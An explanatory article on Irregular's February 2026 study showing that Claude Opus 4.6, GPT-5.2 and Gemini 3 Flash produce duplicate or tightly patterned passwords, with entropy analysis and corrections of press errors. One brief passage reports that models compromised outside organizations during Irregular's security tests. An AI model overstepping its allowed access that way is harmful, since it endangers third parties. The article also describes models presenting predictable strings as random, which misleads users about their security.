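# Duplicate and patterned passwords in Irregular's February 2026 chatbot tests

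## Passwords, randomness and language models before February 2026

A password is a secret string of characters that gives its holder access to an account, a file or a machine. People tend to choose passwords that others can guess, so security specialists have long advised letting software generate them. Some people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for passwords. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a piece of writing. The passwords they produce usually look like those from a password manager, with about sixteen letters, digits and symbols in no apparent order.

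In February 2026 the AI security company Irregular tested whether passwords generated by chatbots are as random as they look. It sent "Please generate a password" 50 times to each of several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each time in a new conversation. It published the answers in *Vibe Password Generation*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave only 30 distinct passwords, one of which appeared 18 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rarely or never repeated a whole password, but their passwords followed narrow patterns.

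### What makes a password hard to guess

The number of guesses an attacker can make at a password depends on the setting. *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2025, distinguishes online from offline guessing. In online guessing, the attacker submits guesses to a login page, and the site can limit the attempts. In offline guessing, the attacker has already stolen the site's database, which normally holds a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to turn back into it. The attacker hashes one guess after another and looks for a match, and the site cannot limit the attempts. *Cracked in under a minute* (2026), an article by the cybersecurity company Kaspersky, reports that a single high-end graphics card in 2024 could make 164 billion guesses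 a second against MD5, an old and fast hash function. Deliberately slow hash functions greatly reduce this rate.

At such speeds a password survives only if the attacker has an unmanageable number of candidates to get through. A secure random generator, the software inside a password manager that picks the characters, achieves this by choosing evenly and unpredictably. Every permitted character has the same chance at every position, and the characters already chosen give no hint of the next. (The technical name is cryptographically secure pseudorandom number generator, or CSPRNG.)

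Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a password is, and n bits correspond to 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. Irregular's example uses a set of 70 characters, made up of 26 capitals, 26 lowercase letters, 10 digits and 8 symbols. Each character chosen with equal probability from this set adds log₂(70) ≈ 6.13 bits, so 16 independent choices give about 98 bits, or some 3 × 10²⁹ possible strings. The graphics card above would need more than 60 billion years to try them all. Eight characters drawn from lowercase letters and digits give about 41 bits, and Kaspersky's *You shall not pass* (2024) reports that a modern card can crack such a password in 17 seconds.

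Entropy falls when some characters are more likely than others. The general formula, introduced by the mathematician Claude Shannon, is H = −Σ p log₂(p), where p is the probability of each character and the sum covers all possible characters. If a faulty generator picks the letter G half the time and shares the other half evenly among the remaining 69 characters, each character is worth 4.05 bits instead of 6.13, and 16 of them about 65 bits instead of 98. (Irregular's estimate of 27 bits for Claude's passwords uses the same formula.) Dependence between characters also lowers entropy. If the second half of a 16-character password follows from the first half by a fixed rule, only the first eight characters are random, and the entropy is 49 bits even if the string looks well mixed.

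Entropy is a property of the method that produced a password, not of the password itself, so nobody can calculate it from a single string without knowing what else the method might have produced. The calculation is simple for a secure random generator because its designers know the probabilities. As NIST points out, entropy is difficult to calculate for passwords that people make up, because people respond to password rules in predictable ways. For example, someone who would have chosen "password" will quite likely choose "Password1!" if a site requires a capital letter, a digit and a symbol.

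### How a language model picks characters

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is often a word or a piece of a word in ordinary prose, but usually a single character in a random-looking password, as Irregular confirmed for GPT-5.2. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

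The model does choose each character partly by chance, and the draw itself may be fair. But the probabilities it draws from are almost inevitably uneven, because training has shaped the model to favor whatever plausibly comes next. They also depend on the characters already chosen. A secure random generator gives every character the same probability, regardless of the characters before it.

Temperature is a setting that changes how uneven the probabilities of the candidate tokens are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become roughly 78, 20 and 2%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 100%. At 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19%. The order never changes,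 and the probabilities become equal only at an infinite temperature. Even then, the output would not be a good password, because the model would be choosing evenly among its whole vocabulary and would produce a jumble of word fragments from many languages.

Two people who type the same request into the same model, in fresh conversations with the same settings, draw from the same list of possible passwords with the same probabilities. Users of a secure random generator also share a list, but this is harmless because it has 3 × 10²⁹ equally likely entries. If some passwords on the list are much more likely than others, the two people have an appreciable chance of getting similar or identical ones. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can write files and run commands, can avoid this by calling a secure random generator instead of choosing the characters itself, and the resulting password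 is as good as the generator.

### What a strength meter measures

Many sites show new users a coloured bar that rates the strength of their password. By 2012 such meters were on almost every signup form, according to *zxcvbn* (Wheeler, 2012), the article that introduced Dropbox's meter of the same name. The simplest meters multiply the password's length by the logarithm of the number of possible symbols, as in the 98-bit calculation above. Wheeler objected that this method is accurate only for random strings, and that people choose patterns.

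Password meters like zxcvbn look for patterns before scoring a password. According to *On the LPSE Password Meter's Discrepancies among Different Datasets*, zxcvbn splits the password into pieces and checks them against dictionary words, repeats, sequences such as 12345, words spelled backwards, keyboard runs such as qwerty, and dates. It scores a dictionary word by its rank in the dictionary, scores whatever is left over by its entropy as a random string, and adds up the scores.

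That treatment of the leftovers is sensible for passwords that people invent, since a person who avoids every known pattern has usually chosen something fairly unpredictable. It fails for a program whose passwords follow other patterns, because a meter rates any string without a word, date or keyboard run as fully random, whatever produced it. If a program answered every request with the same 16 jumbled characters, its output would have zero entropy, but a meter would still rate the password at about 98 bits each time. In a discussion of the quality estimate in the password manager KeePass, a user, wellread1 (2016), noted that the estimator has a sample size of one. It therefore cannot detect patterns that appear only across many passwords.

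### Warnings in 2024 and 2025

The security company Trail of Bits raised the problem in August 2024 as part of a broader complaint. Its article *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* follows a newcomer to cloud computing who asks ChatGPT 4o and Claude Sonnet for code to set up a Windows machine on Microsoft's Azure service. Both models supplied code with an administrator password written into it, though Claude added a reminder to change it. When asked for better passwords, ChatGPT listed some "random" ones without running code to generate them, although it could have. According to the article, ChatGPT was "just emitting some next-most-likely tokens" and would probably give the same list to someone else who asked. Claude first gave what the article calls the proper answer, but complied when the request was reworded slightly.

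Trail of Bits also asked both models for a program that generates passwords. Both wrote one using Python's `random` module, which is unsuitable for security purposes, instead of `secrets`, the module Python provides for them. The work was a demonstration that took a few days. Trail of Bits concluded from how language models operate that different users would receive the same passwords, but did not collect a large sample to measure how often this happens.

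Alexey Antonov, who leads a data science team at Kaspersky, generated 1,000 passwords with each of three models: ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Kaspersky (2025) announced the results in a press release on 30 April 2025, the day before World Password Day. The release says he generated 1,000 passwords using models "including" these three, which leaves unclear whether 1,000 was the total, and some of the press coverage repeated this wording. Kaspersky's blog post of the same day, *Creating an unforgettable password* (2025), gives the figure as 1,000 per model, or 3,000 in total. Mitchell (2025), in *Kaspersky warns AI password generators lack true randomness*, also quotes Antonov on a chart of 1,000 passwords from ChatGPT alone.

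Antonov counted how often each character appeared, checked for digits and special characters, and ran the passwords through a guessing algorithm from an earlier study.

| Model | Favourite characters | Passwords lacking special characters or digits | Passwords not secure enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | x, p | 26% | 33% |
| Llama | #, p | 32% | 87% |
| DeepSeek | t, w | 29% | 88% |

Llama and DeepSeek sometimes made passwords from ordinary words by replacing letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, as in `S1mP1eL1on` and `B@n@n@7`, and both produced variants of `P@ssw0rd`. Some of their passwords were shorter than 12 characters, although their replies recommended at least 12.

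ChatGPT's passwords look far better when viewed one at a time. Kaspersky prints five of them, and the first three, `qLUx@^9Wp#YZ`, `LU#@^9WpYqxZ` and `YLU@x#Wp9q^Z`, contain the same twelve characters in different orders. Twelve independent random choices from a set of 70 characters would give about 74 bits of entropy, but twelve known characters have only 479 million possible orders, or 29 bits. Kaspersky may have picked these examples because they were alike, so the character counts across all thousand passwords are better evidence. Wong (2025), in *Should you use passwords generated by ChatGPT, Deepseek and Llama?*, read the counts off Kaspersky's chart and found 13 characters that each appeared more than 700 times in ChatGPT's passwords. If those passwords averaged 12 characters, an even choice among 70 would have used each character about 170 times. Only two characters appeared more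 than 500 times in Llama's passwords, and DeepSeek's chart was the most even of the three.

A secure random generator using the same 70 characters would produce 12-character passwords that lack digits, symbols or both about 36% of the time, which is more often than any of the three models did. Such omissions may break a website's rules, but at these rates they do not show that the models generate passwords poorly.

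The last column of the table shows the best score for ChatGPT, which used characters least evenly, and the worst for DeepSeek, which used them most evenly. The likely explanation is the guessing algorithm, which Kaspersky had built for its 2024 study of 193 million leaked passwords. It learns which combinations of characters are common in passwords that people have used and tries those first, allowing for tricks such as @ in place of a. It would quickly guess `B@n@n@7`, but it has no reason to try the twelve characters that ChatGPT often rearranges, because people do not use them that way. The 33% is therefore best read as the share of ChatGPT's passwords that an attacker would crack by assuming a person had written them. An attacker who had studied the patterns in ChatGPT's passwords would presumably do better. Antonov made the same point in the press release, calling the models' outputs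 predictable to attackers who understand how the models work.

Neither the press release nor the blog post specifies the wording of the requests, the model versions or the cracking time that counted as secure enough. They also don't specify whether each password came from a fresh conversation, which matters because a model that can see its earlier answers may avoid repeating them or may copy their style. Kaspersky warned that a model could "easily generate the same password for you as for other users", but it didn't publish how many of the 3,000 passwords were duplicates.

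## How the tests were run and first reported

Sky News first reported the research, which Irregular had given exclusively to the broadcaster, on the morning of 18 February 2026 in *Are you using an AI-generated password?* (Manthorpe, 2026). Irregular seems to have published its own article the same day. Field Effect's *Predictable credentials generated by AI tools introduce new risks* (2026) gives 18 February as the release date, although it misprints the year as 2025. By 20 February, a podcast from the security training institute SANS (2026) had linked to the article.

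### Irregular and its customers

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in Israel in 2023 as Pattern Labs. The company had 25 employees when it announced $80 million in funding, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. It mainly tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and its customers include the makers of all the models in the password study. The founders told Calcalist that they have revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Information reports that Google DeepMind has also hired the company.

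In December 2025, two months before the password story, Irregular published an evaluation of GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming. It gave the model up to 1,000 turns at each hacking challenge. OpenAI included the results in the model's system card, the developer's account of a new model's abilities and risks. The average success rate was 79% on simulated network attacks and 80% on finding and exploiting software flaws. Irregular's *Publications* page lists similar evaluations of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rates the difficulty of its hacking challenges on SOLVE, a scale Irregular devised.

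Irregular continued to work for OpenAI after the password study, and in June 2026 it published *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an evaluation it carried out with the company. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from three companies compromised outside organizations during tests with Irregular.

These ties gave Irregular a reason not to embarrass its customers, but as a company that sells AI security, it also benefits from publicity about AI's security flaws. Neither incentive matters much for the counts of repeated passwords, because Irregular printed 50 passwords each for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and anyone can recount them. Readers have to trust that Irregular didn't pick unusually bad batches, but a misleading batch would be easy to expose because repeating the test takes only 50 short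 requests.

### The prompt and the settings

Irregular sent the prompt "Please generate a password." in a new conversation each time, so no model could copy or avoid its earlier answers. GPT-5.2 often offered three to five passwords in one reply and produced 135 in total. Irregular listed only the first password from each of the 50 replies.

Fifty runs are enough to show that a source of passwords is not random, because a single duplicate would be decisive. Fifty passwords make 1,225 possible pairs, and the chance that a secure random generator would produce even one matching pair of 16-character passwords is about 4 in 10²⁷. Fifty runs provide much less information about the rarer passwords a model might produce, since a password with a 1% chance of appearing in each run has a 60% chance of not appearing in the batch.

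The temperature was 0.7, which Irregular describes as a common, recommended value. The researchers had a coding agent write the test scripts and did not notice at first that it had set the temperature.

At a temperature of 0.7, the probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% in the earlier example would become about 69, 26 and 5%. The effect compounds over a whole password. If the same probabilities applied at each of 16 positions, the string made up of the most likely character at every position would be about nine times as common at 0.7 as at 1. The published lists therefore probably contain more repetition than the same models would produce at 1, although a small batch that Irregular collected from Claude at 1 also contained a duplicate.

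### Models without their apps

Irregular tested GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's API, the interface for developers' programs, and Claude Opus 4.6 through AWS Bedrock, an Amazon service that gives developers access to AI models. It does not state how it reached Gemini 3 Flash. In one smaller test, it used a consumer website to ask Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro for pictures of passwords on sticky notes. Much of the coverage said that Irregular had tested chatbots. ITPro's *Using AI to generate passwords is a terrible idea, experts warn*, for example, names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as the chatbots analysed, although ChatGPT is an app and GPT-5.2 is a model.

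The apps add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's message. Bedrock gave Claude no such instructions, and Irregular warns that Claude's behavior may differ slightly as a result. A system prompt could change which password is most common, or how common it is. An app's maker also sets the temperature, which may not be 0.7. Some apps let the model run code, so it could call a secure random generator.

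The exact figures apply to the models as Irregular accessed them. "Chatbot tests" is reasonable shorthand, since the same models run inside the chatbots, but someone who asks for a password in the Claude app might be more or less likely to get a duplicate than the published list suggests.

### Press errors about the prompt

Several outlets described a more detailed request than the one Irregular published. Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Passwords Are Apparently Quite Easy to Crack* says the researchers asked for secure 16-character passwords with special characters, numbers and letters, and in some cases for passphrases. TechRadar's *Don't trust AI to come up with a strong new password* gives the same length and similar character types, and credits The Register, so the description may have spread from there. TechSpot gives the length as 6 characters, almost certainly a misprint for 16.

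The published prompt doesn't specify a length or character types, and the passwords' lengths are consistent with this. Claude's have 14 to 16 characters, Gemini 3 Flash's have 14 to 18, and GPT-5.2's have 16 to 24. Irregular may also have tried stricter requests without publishing the results, but the patterns these articles describe, such as the tendency of GPT-5.2's passwords to start with "v", come from the lists Irregular collected with the short prompt.

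The error makes the results seem less surprising than they are. Irregular's prompt allowed any length and any format, including a string of ordinary words, so the models are the reason all 150 listed passwords are jumbles of letters, digits and symbols. A prompt that demanded exactly 16 characters of certain types would have explained some of the similarity between the passwords.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for one password in each of 50 requests, and the model had no access to the other 49 passwords. Gizmodo also writes that they asked it "to generate 50 unique passwords", which suggests a single request in which the model failed to follow an instruction to avoid duplicates. TechSpot makes a smaller error when it attributes 18 of the 20 duplicates in the Claude list to one string. That string appears 18 times, but its first appearance is not a duplicate, so it accounts for 17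 of the 20.

### Two different counts for Claude

Sky News and Irregular give different figures for Claude. In the batch that Manthorpe describes, only 23 of the 50 passwords Irregular obtained from Claude were distinct, and one, `K9#mPx$vL2nQ8wR`, appeared ten times. Irregular's article reports 30 distinct passwords in 50, with a different string appearing 18 times. NDTV and Malwarebytes' *AI-generated passwords are a security risk* (2026) repeated the count of 23, while ITPro and TechSpot gave 30.

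The two figures come from different batches, and neither is a miscount. The password that appeared ten times in Sky's batch is not in the list Irregular published. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the same model had produced both batches with the same settings, the probability of all ten copies landing in the same batch would be about 1 in 840.

Sky's batch had fewer distinct passwords than Irregular's, but its passwords were harder to guess in one try. An attacker who knew the most common password in each batch and had only one guess would be right 20% of the time for Sky's batch and 36% of the time for Irregular's.

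Sky's batch may well have come from an older model. Manthorpe doesn't name a version, but the four passwords from the batch that appear in his story all begin with `K9#mP` or `K9$mP`. Irregular's article lists the very similar `K7#mP9` as a common opening for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 system card in February 2026, so Irregular could have given Sky a batch from an earlier model and then repeated the test on Opus 4.6 for its own article.

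This remains an inference, because neither Sky nor Irregular explains the difference. Some evidence also suggests that such openings are not limited to the older models. At a temperature of 1, Opus 4.6 gave Irregular the password `K9$mP2xL#nQ5vR8`, which starts with the same six characters as `K9$mP2vL#nX5qR@j`, one of the passwords in Sky's story. A different temperature or a system prompt might therefore explain part of the difference between the batches.

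Sky News also asked Claude for a password. The first answer, `K9#mPx@4vLp2Qn8R`, starts with the same six characters as the most common password in the batch Sky had received. Two passwords from a secure random generator that uses 70 characters would share their first six characters about once in 118 billion tries, so this one request was enough to confirm that Claude's passwords share a pattern. A journalist would probably have used the ordinary Claude app, though Manthorpe does not specify this. If so, the result suggests that the pattern also occurs there.

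Manthorpe writes that Sky News verified the research, which overstates what this check could show. A single password cannot show how often whole passwords repeat, and Manthorpe mentions no similar request to ChatGPT or Gemini. Sky also entered some of the passwords into online strength checkers, which rated them very highly. One checker estimated that a computer would need 129 million trillion years to crack a password from Claude.

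### Responses from the companies and outside experts

Google and Anthropic declined to comment to Sky News. The broadcaster had also contacted OpenAI, but Sky's story contains no reply. Gizmodo contacted all three companies and had heard from none of them when it published.

Lahav told Sky that anyone who had used a password from a chatbot should change it immediately. He wanted the AI companies to instruct their models to call a tool that generates random passwords, much as a person would use a calculator. Graeme Stewart, head of public sector at the security company Check Point, told Sky that the problem was easy to fix and did not mean that "everyone is about to be hacked". Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, recommended in ITPro that organizations ban staff from using public chatbots to generate passwords and give them approved password managers instead.

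In *Entries Tagged "random numbers"*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) was not surprised by the result, since password generation seemed to him exactly the kind of task language models should be bad at. He was more concerned about AI agents that act on their own, because they will create accounts and need passwords for them.

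## The Claude Opus 4.6 batch: 50 passwords, 30 of them distinct

The Claude Opus 4.6 list contains one very common password, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, and many rare ones.

| Times a password appears | Distinct passwords | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 26 | 26 |
| Total | 30 | 50 |

Irregular calls the 30 distinct passwords "unique", although only 26 of them appear just once. The three that appear twice are `g7#Lm9$kQ2&xP4!`, `j7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!` and `K9$mTq2&vLpX#8nR`. The other 20 runs produced repeats, 17 of the most common password and one of each of these three. Like TechSpot's article, Slashdot's *LLM-Generated Passwords Look Strong but Crack in Hours, Researchers Find* (2026) miscounts the identical duplicates as 18 instead of 17.

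The 50 passwords form 1,225 possible pairs. The two passwords match in 156 of these pairs, and 153 of those matches are two copies of the most common password. Two people who sent the same prompt under the same conditions would therefore have had roughly a one in eight chance of getting the same password. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 50 runs. The most common password made up 36% of the batch, but its true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 50%.

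*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports repetition on this scale in a different task and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. In 50 fresh conversations with one prompt, the model gave only 13 distinct sets of six numbers, and the most common set also made up 36% of the answers.

The model can produce more than these 30 passwords. A standard estimate of the chance that the next run gives a new password is the share of runs whose password appeared only once, which here is 26 out of 50, or 52%. Irregular's ten extra requests at a temperature of 1 roughly match this estimate, with six new passwords and four that were already in the batch of 50. Two of those four were the most common password, but the other two had appeared only once in the batch, so some of the rare passwords are evidently common enough to turn up again within a few requests.

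Duplicates are less likely when a model can see its earlier answers. Rob Russell, a commenter on Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026), could not get Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeat a password in multiple tries. He seems to have asked for them all in one conversation, since he describes scolding the model and getting a more varied second set. The first 50 passwords still had a pattern, as they all started with a capital letter.

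### Families of similar passwords

Many of the 30 distinct passwords are close variants of one another. They fall into seven families according to how they begin.

| Opening | Runs | Distinct passwords |
|---|---|---|
| `G7$kL9#m` | 26 | 9 |
| `k7#` | 9 | 9 |
| `g7` | 7 | 6 |
| `j7$kL9#m` | 2 | 1 |
| `x7$` | 2 | 2 |
| `T$9kL#mQ2` | 2 | 2 |
| `K9$mTq2&` | 2 | 1 |

All 26 passwords that start with G have the same first eight characters. In 18 of them, the rest is `Q2&xP4!w`. The other eight end in `W2&xQ4!p`, `W2xQ!pN4`, `W2xQ!pR4`, `Q2xP!vN4`, `P2xQ!vN8`, `W2xP!qZ`, `Qp2&xW` and `Qz!2pX`. Of these endings, `W2xQ!pN4` and `W2xQ!pR4` differ only in the next-to-last character, while `Q2xP!vN4` and `P2xQ!vN8` differ only in the final digit and the positions of P and Q.

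The opening is very common but not universal. One of the ten passwords from the run at temperature 1, `G7$kQ9#mW2xL&p4`, has a Q where the others have an L.

The k family has no exact duplicates, but seven of its nine passwords start with `k7#Tm9$` and the other two with `k7#Lm9$p`. The passwords `k7#Tm9$pLx2&vQ!8` and `k7#Tm9$pLx2&qW4!` share their first 12 characters. In the g family, five of the seven passwords start with `g7#Lm9$k`.

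Some passwords from different families are also closely related. Four small changes turn the most common password into `g7#Lm9$kQ2&xP4!`, one of the three that appear twice:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Most common password | `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` |
| Make the G lowercase | `g7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` |
| Swap `$` and `#` | `g7#kL9$mQ2&xP4!w` |
| Rearrange k, L, m as L, m, k | `g7#Lm9$kQ2&xP4!w` |
| Drop the final w | `g7#Lm9$kQ2&xP4!` |

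These steps only describe how the two strings differ; the model did not edit one into the other. `j7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!` differs from the most common password only in its first letter and the missing w. The seven characters `Q2&xP4!` occur in 22 of the 50 passwords, after three different openings.

The first eight characters of 46 of the 50 passwords follow the same template: a letter, the digit 7, either `$` or `#`, two letters, the digit 9, the other of those two symbols, and another letter. In all 46, the ninth character is a capital letter, and in 45 of them the tenth or eleventh is the digit 2. A secure random generator drawing from 70 characters would match the eight-character template alone about once in 39 million passwords.

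Only the T and K families depart from this template. The two T passwords still contain the familiar fragments `kL` and `mQ2`, but their 7 is near the end instead of in second place. The K password has less in common with the rest of the list, but its opening `K9$m` also occurs in the other Claude batch, the one with 23 distinct passwords that Irregular gave to Sky News.

The proportions of the families may depend on how people access the model. In Irregular's batch, 30 of the 50 passwords start with a capital letter. The security company GitGuardian later collected 200 passwords per model and also found many duplicates from Claude Opus 4.6, but it reports that Claude Opus always started its passwords with a lowercase letter.

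OpenAI's GPT-4o also picks G and 7 often. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked it 200 times for a random letter and 200 times for a random number from 1 to 10. It gave G for 47% of the letters and 7 for 97% of the numbers. In Irregular's Claude batch, 52% of the passwords start with G and 92% have 7 as the second character. The match on G may be a coincidence, since the same study found that models from different companies often favoured different numbers when asked for one from 1 to 100.

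### Which characters appear

Of the 50 passwords, 33 have 16 characters, 12 have 15 and 5 have 14. Their 778 characters include only 33 different ones, out of the 70 that Irregular uses as its standard for a random password. `L`, `9`, `m`, `2`, `$` and `#` occur in every password. These six make up 39% of all the characters, compared with about 9% if all 70 characters were equally likely. `7` occurs in 48 passwords, `k` in 46 and `Q` in 43, while `5` and `@` occur in one password each.

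Irregular writes that most letters of the alphabet never appeared. This is true only if capital and lowercase letters count separately, in which case 30 of the 52 are missing. Ignoring case, 12 of the 26 are missing, including all five vowels. A secure random generator would leave vowels out of about 8% of 16-character passwords, so their absence would mean little in one password, but they are absent from all 50.

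The digits 0, 1, 3 and 6 are also missing, so the batch contains none of the characters that people easily confuse in print, such as capital O and zero, or capital I, lowercase l and 1. Password managers often let users exclude these characters. The KeePass help page *Generation Based on Character Sets*, for example, lists this option. Claude may have learned from passwords made with similar settings. But more than half of the 70 characters are missing from the batch, so the absence of these could also be an accident.

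Irregular noticed that the asterisk never appears and suggested that Claude might avoid it in passwords because it formats its answers in Markdown, where asterisks produce italics and bold type. The lists provide some evidence against this. Claude's passwords also lack % and ^, which have no special meaning in standard Markdown. Gemini formats its replies in Markdown too, yet 43 of the 50 passwords that Irregular collected from Gemini 3 Flash contain an asterisk. Since 37 of the 70 characters are missing from Claude's passwords, the asterisk's absence may not need a separate explanation.

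### No repeated characters, and the card-shuffling objection

None of the 50 passwords contains the same character twice. Irregular considers this very unlikely for truly random passwords, which is correct for the whole list but not for a single password.

To generate a 16-character password with no repeats, a secure random generator must avoid one character on its second choice, two on its third, and so on up to 15 on its last. With 70 characters to choose from, the probability is

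(69/70) × (68/70) × … × (55/70) ≈ 0.16.

About one random password in six would therefore have no repeated characters, so finding one doesn't prove a pattern. The probability rises to 20% for 15-character passwords and 25% for 14-character ones. But the chance that 50 independent random passwords with the same lengths as Claude's would all lack repeated characters is about 1 in 10³⁸. Even if each of the 30 distinct passwords is counted only once to remove the effect of duplicates, the chance is still about 1 in 10²².

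Bruce Schneier quoted Irregular's observations about the list in his post of 26 February 2026, and a commenter, Clive Robinson, objected to the one about repeated characters. He argued that a random sequence can be random in its values or in their order. A shuffled pack of cards is in random order, but no card can appear twice. A password generator could likewise shuffle its characters and take the first 16, and the result would be random even though no character repeated. Robinson thought Irregular should have known this, and said the mistake made him wonder what else in its article was wrong.

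Another commenter, Matthias Urlichs, replied that password generators instead choose each character separately, which is like returning each card to the pack before drawing the next, so repeats are bound to occur in a large enough set of passwords. Robinson answered that dealing from a shuffled pack is more efficient for short strings, and that returning the cards can leak information to an attacker. Urlichs disputed both claims, pointing out that a generator has no physical cards to return and makes a series of independent choices.

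Robinson is right that a generator can avoid repeats and still be secure. KeePass has a setting that allows each character to occur at most once, which it classes as reducing security and recommends only when a website's rules require it. But ruling out repeats lowers the entropy of a 16-character password only from about 98 bits to 95, which leaves about 5 × 10²⁸ equally likely passwords. The missing repeats are therefore evidence that Claude did not choose each character independently and evenly, but they do not by themselves make its passwords weak.

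Card shuffling also cannot explain the rest of the list. If a generator dealt 50 passwords of 16 characters from a pack of 70, shuffling the pack well before each password, the chance of even one duplicate would be about 2 in 10²⁶. Every card would be equally likely to come first, and two passwords would share their first eight characters about once in 380 trillion pairs. In Claude's list, 26 of the 50 passwords start with the same eight characters.

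None of Claude's 50 passwords contains both the capital and lowercase forms of the same letter, which is another argument against the card-shuffling explanation. A pack of 70 characters has k and K as separate cards, and only about 21% of fair 16-character deals would avoid including both forms of some letter. The chance that 50 such deals would all avoid it is less than 1 in 10³⁰.

Irregular guesses that Claude avoids repeating a character within a password because the repeat would make it look less random. The list cannot confirm this, but there is evidence of a similar habit in an older model. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, collected 10,000 sequences of supposedly random digits from ChatGPT-3.5 and compared them with an earlier study of 37 people. If the digits were truly random, 10% of neighbouring pairs would repeat a digit. The figure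 was 7.6% for the people and 0.1% for ChatGPT-3.5.

People tend to avoid repetition when they try to be random, and a model trained on their writing could pick up the habit. This would not explain why the model avoided repeats so much more strongly than the people did. Harrison's test also covered only neighbouring digits, while Claude's passwords have no repeats anywhere. The absence of pairs such as k and K does fit Irregular's guess, since a reader may see them as the same letter twice, whereas a random generator treats them as unrelated characters.

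## GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and how the models compared

GPT-5.2 almost never repeated a whole password, but half of its passwords were variations on one string. Its 50 replies included 135 passwords, an average of 2.7 per reply, so at least eight replies must have contained fewer than three. Irregular's list contains only the first password from each reply.

That list has 49 distinct passwords. Only `vK7!pQ2#Lm9@tR4$` appears twice, and another, `vG7!pQ2#Lm9@tR4$`, differs from it by one letter. This one repeat is enough to rule out a secure random generator.

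The first characters vary much less than Claude's. Of the 50 passwords, 44 start with `v`, one with `V` and five with `m`, and all five of those have a `v` or `V` later. Irregular writes that almost half of the passwords starting with `v` continue with `Q`, and ITPro repeated this, but the list shows 25 of 44, or 57%.

### Variations on vQ7!mZ2#

The 25 passwords that start with `vQ` have only seven different openings of eight characters, all very similar.

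| First eight characters | Passwords |
|---|---|
| `vQ7!mZ2#` | 18 |
| `vQ7!mZ2@` | 2 |
| `vQ7!mZ3#` | 1 |
| `vQ7!mT2#` | 1 |
| `vQ7!m2Z#` | 1 |
| `vQ7!nZ3#` | 1 |
| `vQ8!mZ2#` | 1 |

The character after `vQ7!mZ2#` is also easy to predict because it is always `L`, `T`, `p` or `t`, each of which occurs four or five times. Many endings reuse the same fragments, such as `L9@`, `tR` and `wX`.

Most of the other passwords have the same structure with different letters. They use blocks of four characters: a lowercase and a capital letter in either order, then a digit, then a symbol. Of the 50 passwords, 47 start with two such blocks, and 25 are made up entirely of them. The symbols also tend to come in the same order. In 45 passwords the first three are `!`, `#` and `@`, and in 39 of those the fourth is `$`.

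GPT-5.2's passwords are far weaker than this structure allows because the same characters keep filling the same places. The structure would do little harm if the model filled it in at random. Each block would then have 2 × 26 × 26 × 10 × 8 = 108,160 possibilities, or 16.7 bits, so a password of five blocks would have about 84 bits of entropy. The graphics card that makes 164 billion guesses a second would need almost three million years to try every such password.

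GPT-5.2's passwords are longer than Claude's. Thirty-five of the 50 have 20 characters, seven have 16 and the other eight have 22 to 24. The extra length can add less than it seems to. For example, `vQ7!mZ2#tL9@pR4$` is a complete password in the list and also the first 16 characters of `vQ7!mZ2#tL9@pR4$Xn6^cD`. Two others, `vQ7!mZ2#pL9@tR5$wX8^` and `vQ7!mZ2#pL9@tR5$wX8&nC3`, have the same first 19 characters.

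Like Claude's list, GPT-5.2's contains no asterisk. Irregular's Markdown explanation fits GPT-5.2 somewhat better than Claude, because the asterisk is the only symbol above the digits 1 to 8 on a US keyboard that is missing from GPT-5.2's list.

### Gemini 3 Flash: no duplicates, many near-duplicates

All 50 passwords from Gemini 3 Flash are distinct, but 41 of them start with the same letter, 20 with `K` and 21 with `k`. The other nine start with a digit, `G` or `v`, and all have a `K` or `k` later on. Irregular writes that almost half of the passwords start with `K` or `k`, which is true only of each letter case separately.

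Of the 50 passwords, 21 begin with one of three strings: `kP9#v` (eight), `K#7v!m` (seven) or `kP9!v` (six). All 50 contain `!`, `2` and `9`, and 43 contain `*`. A random 16-character password would contain any particular character about 21% of the time.

Some of the passwords are distinct only in a narrow sense:

| Password | Near-duplicate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| `kP9#vR2!mZ6*qT4` | `kP9#vR2!mZ6*qT4$` | One character added |
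| `kP9!vR#2mZ*7qL` | `kP9!vR#2mZ*7qL1x` | Two characters added |
| `kP9#vL2!mX7*qR4$` | `kP9#vL2!mX7*qR5$` | One digit changed |

In other cases, Gemini's passwords contain the same fragments in a different order. Both `8#kL9$vP2!mQ5*zR` and `8#kL2!vP9$mR5*qZ` start with `8#kL` and have `vP` in the same place, but `9$` and `2!` are swapped. Comparing only the beginnings of passwords would miss some of these similarities.

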